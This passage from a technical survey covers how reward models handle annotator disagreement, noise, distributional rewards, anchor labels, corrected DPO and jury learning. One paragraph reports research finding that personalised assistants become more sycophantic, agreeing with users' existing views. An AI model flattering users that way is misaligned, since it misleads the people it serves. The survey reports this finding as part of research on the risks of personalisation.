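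Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because the offset cancels when one person compares two responses and a positive slope can't reverse their order. Offsets alone produced most of the improvement, even when Raj scrambled the reward scores. The method had therefore learned mainly who gives high ratings, which is weak evidence of which answers they like.

### Weak preferences and noisy answers

Someone who seems to have weak preferences may just be inconsistent. Give annotator j utilities u_jA and u_jB and an error scale s_j. The annotator then chooses A with probability

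σ((u_jA − u_jB) / s_j).

An annotator with a utility gap of 1 and an error scale of 1 chooses the higher-utility response 73% of the time, and so does an annotator with a gap of 2 and an error scale of 2. Repeating the comparison doesn't distinguish them, because both would reverse their answer 39% of the time. A test–retest design can show that a difference in choice probabilities lasts, but not whether it comes from taste or carefulness.

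Comparisons involving several features provide more information. In this example, three annotators choose between answers that differ only in accuracy, then between answers that differ only in length.

| Annotator | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Chooses the more accurate answer | Chooses the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
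| Cal | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 62% |

Ben's weights are both half of Ana's, so he could have her tastes and twice her noise, or he could care half as much about everything. Cal differs from Ana only on brevity, which a single error scale can't explain.

In 1993 the choice modellers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere used this idea to build a test for comparing two sets of choices. An analyst fits the same weights to both sets but lets the error scale differ. If separate weights fit hardly any better, a difference in noise is enough to explain how the two sets differ.

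Other researchers extended the approach to individuals, using models that they said could separately estimate how much people vary in their tastes and in their error scales. In 2012 Stephane Hess and John Rose argued that such models can't separate the two. A random error scale multiplies all of a person's weights by the same factor, which is just one way for the weights to vary together. If adding it improves the fit, that may be because the weights now have a more flexible distribution, even if people don't differ in noise.

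The reward models in this section mostly do not account for differences in noise between annotators. Chen and colleagues say that the curve linking scores to choices could differ between people, which would allow for different amounts of noise, but their model uses one curve for everyone. LoRe and variational preference learning both use the standard logistic curve, so differences in noise end up in the estimates of taste.

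LoRe's weights can make this especially misleading. Let one basic score put detailed answers 2 points above brief ones and the other put them 2 points below. A careful annotator who likes detail chooses it 88% of the time and gets a weight of 1 on the first score. A careless annotator with the same taste chooses it only 62% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5. Solving

2w − 2(1 − w) = 0.5

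gives w = 0.625. The fit has turned carelessness into a 37.5% taste for brevity.

The pairs with obvious answers that developers use to detect guessing would help here too. An annotator who gets those pairs right but chooses inconsistently between longer and shorter responses probably has a weak preference about length.

### Using linked answers to estimate an average

Annotator information is also useful to a developer who wants a single model for everyone. The developer can't identify the response with the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons, but Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator can help.

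Take three equally common types of people whose reward gaps between A and B are 3, −1 and −1. The average gap is ⅓ in favour of A, yet people choose A only 49.7% of the time. Standard DPO treats the pooled choice rate as σ of the average gap, which here would be 58%. Shirali and colleagues add a correction that depends on V, the variance of the gap between people:

pooled rate ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V.

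Here d is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. With d = ⅓ and V = 3.56, the formula gives 51%, much closer to the true rate.

To estimate V, they train a model on pairs of comparisons by the same person to predict the chance that someone makes two particular choices. They then apply the model to the same comparison twice, which imitates a test–retest design without asking anyone to repeat an answer. If the dataset has no repeats, the model must extrapolate from people's answers to different comparisons, and the data can't be used to check whether it does so correctly.

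If every type gives a choice on every pair, an exact method is to keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. In the example, all three choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.069, and all three choose B with probability 0.025. A therefore gets 73% of the unanimous votes, which is σ(1), where 1 is the sum of the three gaps.

This works for any gaps because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z. The odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are the product of the types' individual odds, so

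P(all choose A | all agree) = σ(sum of the gaps).

Dividing the sum by the number of types gives the average, so the loss is the usual DPO loss on unanimous pairs, with the score gap multiplied by the number of types.

The method wastes most of its data. In the example, only 9.4% of votes are unanimous, so each usable label takes about 32 individual choices. If there were ten types, all indifferent, only one vote in 512 would be unanimous.

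Shirali and colleagues prove that a loss that trains the language model directly cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, any such loss that finds the right answer with unlimited data must ignore split votes. At the right answer, the slope of the loss must average to zero over all the ways people might vote, whatever their choice probabilities. The proof considers cases where some types are almost certain to choose A and others are almost certain to choose B, so that only a few voting patterns remain likely. The resulting equations can all hold only if split votes contribute nothing to the slope.

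They tested the loss on a version of HH-RLHF with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the unanimous dataset, the researchers drew new votes on each pair until all three types agreed. The comparison doesn't count the discarded votes, which would be the main expense with real people.

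The method also requires that people sometimes vary their choices on the same pair. If each type always chooses the same response in a given pair, a pair on which the types disagree never gets a unanimous vote, however often the developer asks.

Shirali and colleagues suggest, as a more practical alternative, training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the average to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the votes but requires a model for every type. Like the exact method, it gives noisier types less weight.

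### Checking for noise learned as taste

A flexible model can infer differences in taste between people whose tastes are identical. If everyone chooses detailed answers 70% of the time and each person makes ten comparisons, about 15% of people will choose the detailed answer five times or fewer, and another 15% will choose it at least nine times. A model that fit these counts exactly would treat the first group as indifferent or preferring brevity, and the second as strongly preferring detail.

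Repeats can expose this mistake. Imagine an extreme model that memorises each annotator's first answer and predicts the same answer again.

| Population | Accuracy on first answers | Accuracy on second answers | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% choose A, and 20% of answers change on repeat | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 100% | 58% | 70% |

In the first population, the memorised answers partly reflect lasting preferences, so they predict repeated comparisons better than the pooled model does. In the second population, they are noise, so personalising makes the predictions worse.

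Without repeats, a developer can shuffle the annotator codes among people who judged the same pairs and refit the model. Shuffling preserves the pooled choice rates but breaks the link between a person's answers, so if the model still fits the training data better than pooling does, the improvement comes from the model's flexibility. Testing on later answers also helps. When Raj fitted the adjustments to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, error fell by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% for random splits, which suggests that most of the differences in rating habits persisted into the later ratings.

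Low accuracy for the annotators a model predicts worst can be due to chance. Cai and colleagues give extra weight in training to people whose answers the model predicts badly, so that it doesn't neglect unusual tastes. On PRISM, its accuracy was 37.9% for the tenth of new people it predicted worst. But Raj's version of PRISM has about 19 comparisons per participant, which would leave about ten for testing. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone, its accuracy for the unluckiest tenth would still be about 37% with ten comparisons each. Inconsistent people are also hard to predict, and giving them more weight would train the model on more of their noise.

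## Fitting reward models that output a distribution

Annotator-conditioned models need a record of who made each comparison. Without that record, a developer can still train a *distributional reward model*, which gives each response a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as *distributional preference learning*. The range shows how a response's value varies with hidden context, such as who the annotator is. It does not measure uncertainty from limited data, so it can stay wide however many comparisons the developer collects.

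### Two ways to describe the spread

In the mean-and-variance form, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the response's utility is a draw from that normal distribution. When an annotator chooses A over B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

This is Thurstone's Case III, with a network predicting the mean and standard deviation of each answer's reward from the text. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. Answer A complies and has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while answer B refuses and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that people choose A 69% of the time. If both standard deviations were 0.5, it would predict 92%.

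In the categorical form, the network divides probability among fixed utility values, u_1 to u_n. The loss is

−log Σ_i Σ_j p_i(A) p_j(B) w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if u_i is greater than u_j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the chance that a random draw for A beats a random draw for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten values between 0 and 1. Unlike a normal curve, this form can represent two camps with nobody in between.

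Both forms draw the two utilities independently, although the same person judges both responses. Suppose half the annotators like jokes and half don't, but everyone agrees on which of two jokes is funnier. Comparisons between the jokes will be nearly unanimous, so the model can fit them with narrow distributions, even though people disagree about the value of both. Only comparisons with a serious answer would reveal that disagreement.

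### How much the response explains

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a fitted model with

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[s²]).

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and E[s²] is the average variance within a response's distribution. An r² of 1 means the visible text explains all the variation in utility, and a lower value means hidden context explains more of it.

The value of r² also depends on which responses are in the dataset. If the means have a variance of 4 and the distributions have an average variance of 1, r² is 0.8. If the developer keeps only responses of similar quality, so that the variance of the means falls to 1, r² drops to 0.5, even though people disagree no more than before.

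### The 2023 experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. When a model is trained on both kinds of comparison, its input doesn't include which criterion the annotator used, so the criterion is hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
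|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two objectives lowered r² for both kinds of model. But the two kinds give quite different values for the same data, so a single r² means little unless it is compared with another from the same kind of model.

The researchers had also made the hidden context harder to infer. In the original dataset, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels and ordinary requests with helpfulness labels, so a model could guess the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels 63% of the time when both used the same objective. The drop in r² would probably be smaller on the original data.

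They then made the reward model more cautious by scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33s. In the example above, the dangerous answer gets 1 − 4.65 = −3.65 and the refusal gets −1.16, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean.

The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

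| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

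The distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model when answers were scored by their means. They did better than the standard model when answers were scored by a low percentile, but their helpfulness accuracy was about two points lower. The low percentile worked because the harmful answers were the ones on which the two objectives conflicted. The same rule would penalise a joke that half of users love, or a long technical answer that people find hard to judge.

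### What can widen a distribution

Because the comparisons are anonymous, the model's 69% for the dangerous answer could come from annotators who each choose inconsistently or from groups who consistently disagree. It could also come from different instructions, if the developer asked 69% of annotators to judge helpfulness and the rest to judge harmlessness. In that case, they would all agree if they had the same instructions.

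The loss is the same in all three cases, so a wide distribution can be evidence that something hidden affects the choice, but it can't show what. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers knew why the combined data had a lower r² because they had mixed the objectives themselves.

In other models, such variation comes from the annotator or the prompt instead of the response. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes one true reward for everyone and a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics. A person with a large positive scale usually chooses the response with the higher reward, while a scale of zero or below indicates a non-expert or even adversarial annotator. Under this assumption, a minority with stable preferences opposite to the majority's would look adversarial.

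In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give each prompt its own noise scale. They caution that the fitted scale may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task or unclear instructions, as well as errors in the models used to estimate it.

### Why comparisons don't determine the mean and spread

Even the total spread is hard to learn from comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out two changes to a mean-and-variance model that leave the likelihood of every comparison the same:

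- **Translation:** adding the same constant to every mean.
- **Joint scaling:** multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number.

Bradley–Terry scores can also be shifted by a constant without changing the loss. Joint scaling leaves the distributional model's loss unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction in that loss by the same number.

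Neither change affects r² if it applies to the whole dataset. But the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as with Bradley–Terry scores, and so can the multiplier. For example, suppose the model above, with an r² of 0.8, has the same average score on two halves of the prompts. Adding 10 to every answer's score in one half raises the variance of the means from 4 to 29 and r² to 0.97, but changes none of the predictions. Because the multiplier can also differ between prompts, comparisons alone can't establish that an answer to one prompt is more contested than an answer to another.

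Within a prompt, there may be too few comparisons to determine even the relative spreads. A model of n responses has n means and n spreads, or 2n − 2 unknowns once someone has fixed the zero point and the unit. The number of pairwise rates is n(n − 1)/2, which doesn't reach the number of unknowns until there are four responses, and HH-RLHF has two per prompt. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, these two fits are equally good:

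| | Mean of A | Spread of A | Mean of B | Spread of B | 1st percentile of A | 1st percentile of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 0.74 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| A is contested | 1.59 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

A developer who scores by the 1st percentile would prefer A under one fit and B under the other. Which fit the network produces depends on what it has learned from other prompts. Evenly split pairs are even less informative about the spreads, because equal means predict 50% whatever the spreads are.

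This may help explain why plain mean-and-variance models have had mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 thesis by Evan Frick in which such models did about as well as Bradley–Terry. In their own tests, the plain model sometimes did better than Bradley–Terry and sometimes worse, and its mean and spread were strongly correlated.

### Two anchor questions

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding judgments of single responses. For each response, two *anchor* labels record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold, t₁, and a high threshold, t₂. In practice, one could ask whether the answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. The share of people who answer yes to question k is

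q_k = Φ((μ − t_k) / s).

Converting each share into standard deviations of a normal curve, z_k, gives two equations with two unknowns. Their solution is

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people call answer A at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0.5 and the spread is 0.5. If 60% call answer B at least acceptable and 40% call it excellent, z₁ and z₂ are about 0.25 and −0.25, so the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2. People comparing A with B would split evenly, so their choices would not show that the spreads differ.

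The anchor answers alone determine both numbers, but Fang and colleagues train on comparisons too. Their bound on the estimation error depends mainly on the smaller of the two datasets, so a huge number of comparisons can't make up for very few anchors.

The solution assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds. Someone who calls nearly every answer excellent adds to the spread of the anchor answers, but that habit cancels out when the same person compares two responses. Rating habits can differ substantially between people, as Raj found in PRISM. The solution also assumes a normal curve, which can't be tested with two questions because some normal curve fits any two shares. A third threshold would make this assumption testable.

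### Tests of the anchor method

In a simulation with known means and spreads, the anchored model recovered both. It still did better than the plain model when the researchers randomly changed 40% of the anchor labels.

In the tests on real data, the anchors came from AI systems instead of people. Either the Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge scored every response, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on MultiPref or HelpSteer2. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, and PPE-P uses people's votes between chatbot answers.

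| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

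The anchors helped most on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. On people's votes, they improved on Bradley–Terry by at most 1.4 points. Some of the gain may come from the anchor sources' own accuracy in identifying good answers. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any of the models it helped to train. But this can't explain the whole gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7% there, and the MultiPref model trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's anchors scored 83.1%. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same anchor labels would help to show how much of the gain comes from the labels themselves.

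These anchors also contain no human disagreement. Each response has one score, so its pair of labels is fixed, but the theory requires the labels to vary as the response's utility varies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the anchor loss alone would push every spread towards zero. The fitted spread may therefore partly measure how hard it is to predict Skywork's or DeepSeek's scores. Fang and colleagues found that anchors weakened the correlation between mean and spread, but this doesn't show that the spread measures disagreement between people.

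They also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and to train a small language model with reinforcement learning. They measured answer quality in both tests with another reward model. The anchored models outperformed the others in both, and scoring by a lower percentile improved the selection. In reinforcement learning, the plain mean-and-variance model soon led to worse answers.

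Khorasani and colleagues try to fix the scale with annotators' ratings of preference strength instead. They translate each rating into a margin, the number of points by which the preferred response should lead. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, offsets of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce all three, so the margins add no information about the scale. If the margin for A over C were 1, no offsets would reproduce all three, and the margins would fix the scale. Their theorem assumes exact values from the model, which real ratings don't supply. Most of their prompts also have only one pair of responses, and offsets can always reproduce a single margin. They therefore estimate the scale with a network that pools information across prompts.

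### Correcting DPO with linked comparisons

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that uses the variance between people only to improve the estimate of the average reward. The correction's formula, given in the previous section, comes from a Taylor expansion.

Let d_j be person j's reward gap between A and B, with mean d and variance V across people. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, person j chooses A with probability σ(d_j). Expanding this around the mean gives

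σ(d_j) ≈ σ(d) + σ′(d)(d_j − d) + ½σ″(d)(d_j − d)².

Averaging over people removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean average to zero, and replaces the squared deviation in the last term with V. The result is σ(d) + ½σ″(d)V, and standard DPO keeps only σ(d).

When d is positive, σ″(d) is negative, so disagreement lowers the pooled rate and DPO underestimates the average preference. Suppose half of people have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 1.5, so that d is 1 and V is 0.25. Standard DPO predicts a pooled rate of 73.1% at that average gap, while the corrected formula gives 72.0%, which matches the true rate.

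Shirali and colleagues prove that V can't be estimated by minimising a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons, because the result depends on the population only through the pooled rate. Two comparisons from the same person provide the missing information. Let J₁ be the probability that one person chooses A both times, and J₂ the probability of choosing A and then B. Their sum is the pooled rate, so

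J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² = Var(p_j),

where p_j is σ(d_j). This is the covariance identity for repeated comparisons, with the choices coded as 1 and 0. In the earlier example where 20 of 100 people changed their answer, it is 0.60 − 0.70² = 0.11.

To convert this into a variance of rewards, use the slope of the logistic curve. Near the mean, a small difference in d_j changes p_j by σ′(d) times as much, so Var(p_j) ≈ σ′(d)²V and

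V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(d)².

J₁ and J₂ come from the previous section's model of paired choices, which can learn from one person's answers to different prompts.

The approximation works well when people's gaps are close together. With gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, it estimates V at 0.246, and the true value is 0.25. For the three types in the previous section, with gaps of 3, −1 and −1, it underestimates V at 1.76 instead of 3.56, because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. The corrected rate is then 55%, about two fifths of the way from DPO's 58% to the true 50%.

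When annotators disagree more widely, the corrected formula can give the average gap the wrong sign. In the 70/30 example, with a variance of 0.11, the formula predicts at most about 60% for A whenever the average favours A. It reaches 70% only if the average favours B by 2.4. But if the annotators follow the true-and-error model, the average favours A by about 1.1.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial problem with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of user preferred responses at different distances from the prompt's position. Standard DPO favoured the middle type's choice, while the average reward was highest near the choices of the other two. Corrected DPO favoured the responses with the highest average reward, and multiplying the correction by a number above 1 brought the learned policy closer to the ideal one. In theory,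 the multiplier should be exactly 1, but a larger one may compensate for underestimating V. They did not test this correction on a language model.

### What anchors and linked comparisons cost

Linking comparisons made by the same person takes little extra work if annotators already judge several pairs, because the developer only has to store a code for each person. To get anchors from people, annotators must rate every response in the anchor dataset, though those already comparing two responses have read both. Fang and colleagues found that using half of their anchor labels worked nearly as well as using all of them.

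| Data | Extra cost | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor answers from many people | Two yes-or-no answers per response | Each response's mean and total spread | How much of the spread is noise |
| Linked comparisons of different pairs | A code for each annotator | Disagreement about a pair, if the joint model extrapolates correctly | Which response causes the disagreement |
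| Linked repeats of one comparison | A code and a second judgment | Disagreement about that pair, directly | Which response causes the disagreement |

A developer could combine the two by storing annotator codes with the anchor answers and repeating some of the questions. The repeats would help show how much of a response's spread comes from lasting differences between people.

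## Deciding whether to average out, represent or question disagreement

If people compare the same pair of responses repeatedly and can abstain, a developer can estimate τ, the persistent disagreement between people, and α, the share of answers that don't reflect a strict preference. Saravanan and colleagues use these estimates in a rule for what to do next.

### A rule with two thresholds

The rule compares each quantity with a threshold, in this order:

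1. If α is above its threshold, ask further before using the answers.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalise.
3. Otherwise, average the answers.

Saravanan and colleagues put α first as the cautious choice. This order also prevents unnecessary personalisation. If 40% of people always prefer A and 60% have no preference, τ is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.15, a developer who looked only at τ would personalise even though nobody prefers B.

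Asking further means finding out why people had no preference. If most say the answers are equally good, either will do for them. If they can't compare the answers because one is more accurate and the other is kinder, asking about accuracy and kindness separately may work better.

In the simulations described earlier, Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule on 360 pairs, 120 for each action, with both thresholds at 0.15.

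| Correct action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask further | 0.02 | 0.35 |

All three groups had the same set of underlying choice rates, so anonymous comparisons could not show which action was correct. The baseline for anonymous data always averaged, so it was right for a third of the pairs by design. The rule needed repeats to identify which pairs to personalise and abstentions to identify which needed further questions.

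The rule can still go wrong on individual pairs. For an evenly split pair with a τ of 0.02, an estimate from 64 repeats exceeds 0.15 about one time in six. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee that the rule chooses the correct action on all 360 pairs, with 95% probability, would require about 20,000 repeats per pair. Most developers could apply the rule only to groups of similar pairs.

In the 70/30 example, τ is 0.44, well above 0.15, but repeats alone are consistent with any α from 0 to 0.40. The rule is to personalise for the true-and-error population, where α is 0, and to ask further questions for the population with α = 0.40, which includes 40 coin-tossers who have no preference. About 50 answers with an option to abstain would usually be enough to tell these two populations apart.

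The 0.15 threshold was a simulation setting, and the theory works with any thresholds. With a τ threshold of 0.5, the rule would never personalise the 70/30 example. When people form two fixed camps, τ is four times the product of the camps' shares, so a 0.15 threshold corresponds to a minority of about 4%. The rule would average away a firm 3% minority however much the answer mattered to them, because τ does not measure what people stand to lose. Whoever is responsible for the system therefore has to set the thresholds, and should set them lower for medical advice than for tone.

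### Consistent annotators who answer different questions

Some disagreements pass every test in the rule but still don't call for personalising. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators can pass a retest and yet read "helpful" differently, for example as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this *measurement non-invariance*, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

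Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. Answer A explains how to arrange a cremation and answer B offers condolences. If half the annotators read "helpful" as informative and half read it as supportive, they split evenly and each gives the same answer every time. τ is then 1 and α is 0, so under the rule the developer would personalise. But nearly all the annotators might choose B if the developer asked which answer they would rather receive on the day their dog died.

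*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) separates a person's definition of a quality from the threshold at which they say an item has it. Comparing two items doesn't require a threshold, so comparisons remove the effect of different thresholds, but annotators can still disagree because they define the quality differently.

*Differential item functioning analysis* can detect when two groups interpret a question differently. It looks for questions that the groups answer differently even when their members are alike on the quality the question should measure. For example, a developer who asks annotators which of two answers is more helpful could also ask, over many pairs, which is more informative and which is more comforting. The developer would then select the cases in which annotators from both groups agree that answer A is more informative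 and answer B more comforting. If 80% of one group but only 30% of the other call A more helpful in those cases, the groups are using "helpful" differently.

That gap could still come from taste, because people may share a definition of "helpful" and disagree about how much comfort is worth. Asking them which answer they would rather receive helps to show whether it does. If the gap disappears, the word "helpful" probably caused it. If it remains, the groups may want different things, and personalising is an option again.

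*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related method to language models that rate hate speech. Its statistical model includes an interaction between rater and question. The largest gaps between language models and people suggested that the models took questions about severe content more literally but applied the overall "hate speech" label more broadly. Correcting for each rater's general strictness would not remove such a difference.

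Such analyses need several questions about the same quality and some idea of which groups to compare. Without these, a researcher can ask annotators in interviews what they took "helpful" to mean when they chose. A few interviews may reveal an interpretation nobody thought to test.

Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that instructions can leave open whose standards to apply. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could have judged by company policy, their own views or those of the wider community. The remedy is to ask a clearer question, such as which answer best fits the policy or whether most people would find an answer offensive. Developers should not pool replies to these different questions as if they answered the same one.

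### Why a lasting disagreement may not need two answers

A lasting view can be mistaken even when everyone understands the question. In the vitamin D example from Chew and colleagues, the lasting difference between the two annotators comes from medical expertise. If half a population held each view, τ would be 1 and the rule would call for personalisation. That would give half the users false information, so the developer needs a medical source instead.

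An unstable answer, however, may reflect a real conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the person in PRISM who gave two very different ratings to the same neutral reply about Kanye West may have seen it once as balanced and once as evasive. If everyone wavered evenly between a neutral reply and a blunt one, τ would be 0 and the average would be a tie. The developer might do better to write a third reply that is both fair and direct. An option to abstain would reveal this conflict only if people noticed it while choosing.

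Saravanan and colleagues accept that τ can't show whether a lasting difference should be preserved. For Coyne, that depends on why the developer consulted annotators. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

| Role of the annotators | Example | How to treat a firm 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's own judgment | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | As people who misjudged what the developer wants |
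| Give evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | As probably wrong, unless they know something the majority doesn't |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | As part of the result, recorded as a proportion |
| Exercise authority | Should the assistant take a side in a political controversy? | As voters who are owed a fair procedure |

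For factual questions, the case for following the majority rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Errors are not independent when people share a misconception, so seventy people who learned the same false claim are no more reliable than one of them.

Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a system's behaviour only as a random or representative group, not as individuals, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgements.

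Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as style and accuracy, but leaves open how to weigh the results against one another. Developers also have to decide which role fits each question, and people may disagree about that. For example, some consider harmfulness a matter of fact, while others think communities define it.

### Personalise, report the spread or choose a jury

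Personalising suits matters such as length and tone, because users who like detail can have it with little effect on anyone else. It is poorly suited to decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a forum keeps or deletes a comment.

A personalised assistant may also learn to agree with its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement, although user context did not have this effect in GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that personalisation can increase sycophancy, both when the model's context matches the user's identity and through social context more broadly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) raises another risk, that users will mostly see views they already hold.

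This research mainly concerns profiles and conversation history, so it is only indirect evidence about annotator-conditioned reward models. But if someone consistently prefers answers that confirm their opinions, an accurate model of their preferences will reward those answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) distinguishes adapting to a person's emotions and tone from adopting their beliefs. As a safeguard, a developer could allow the first and restrict the second.

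Reporting the spread shows the disagreement without guessing what each user wants. An assistant can explain that people differ over a question, and a moderator can review a comment that 40% of people would call toxic. Coyne favours proportions over majority labels when the aim is to learn a community's standards. However, the moderator still has to decide whether the comment stays. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) also object in *Jury Learning* that a proportion doesn't show who disagrees or why. If the proportion comes from anonymous data, some of the 40% may be noise.

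One approach is to choose explicitly whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator then sets the makeup of a 12-person jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws annotators who match that makeup and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages.

The mix of annotators can decide whether a majority calls a comment toxic. Suppose that 60% of women and 30% of men would call a comment toxic. In a pool that is 80% men, 36% would call it toxic. The expected share rises to 45% with six women and six men, and to 52.5%, a majority, with nine women and three men.

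Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed the choices of 16. The original annotators were 74% White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members. On average, 13.6% of their decisions differed from a standard classifier's. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose classification changed, with 46.4% of pairs of ratings in conflict, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

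The new juries may not have caused all of these changes, because the jury model predicted average ratings better than the standard classifier even when its jurors were the dataset's own annotators. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of people would show how many decisions changed because of the moderators' choices.

The main advantage of a jury is that outsiders can see and contest the choice of jurors, provided the developer publishes the jury's composition, as Gordon and colleagues recommend. They also acknowledge serious risks. A platform could pick jurors who will give the verdict it wants, then blame them for it. The model may misrepresent people from small groups, and the data may expose private details such as sexual orientation. Women also disagree with one another, so a juror who is a woman can't represent women in general. Partly for this reason, the system models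 individuals and shows how each one compares with others in the same group.

Coyne treats jury learning as an exercise of authority, but a jury hand-picked by a moderator is not random and may not be representative, so its authority is doubtful by Coyne's own conditions. The moderators' reasons for choosing jurors fit better with treating the jury as a source of evidence. Ten of the 16 moderators prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted, whose members may recognise harms that others miss.

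### Questions for a claim about what people prefer

Coyne warns that developers may say they defer to annotators while keeping most of the control. Readers can ask four questions about any claim that a reward model represents what people prefer.

1. **Whom did the developer ask, and what did the instructions say?** OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and their selection process counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Agreement within such a pool is weak evidence of agreement among users. Anthropic's researchers, in work from 2022 that Coyne also discusses, did not select for agreement and let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. That preserves more disagreement, but some of it may be about the words.

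2. **Which pairs did people compare?** A pooled ranking can change with the other responses in the sample, so the developer should report where the responses came from and which pairs they removed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the researchers removed every comparison in which even one annotator had said that neither response was valid.

3. **Did anyone judge the same pair twice?** Without repeats, the developer can't say how many people would choose the same response again. It also matters whether annotators could say that they had no preference.

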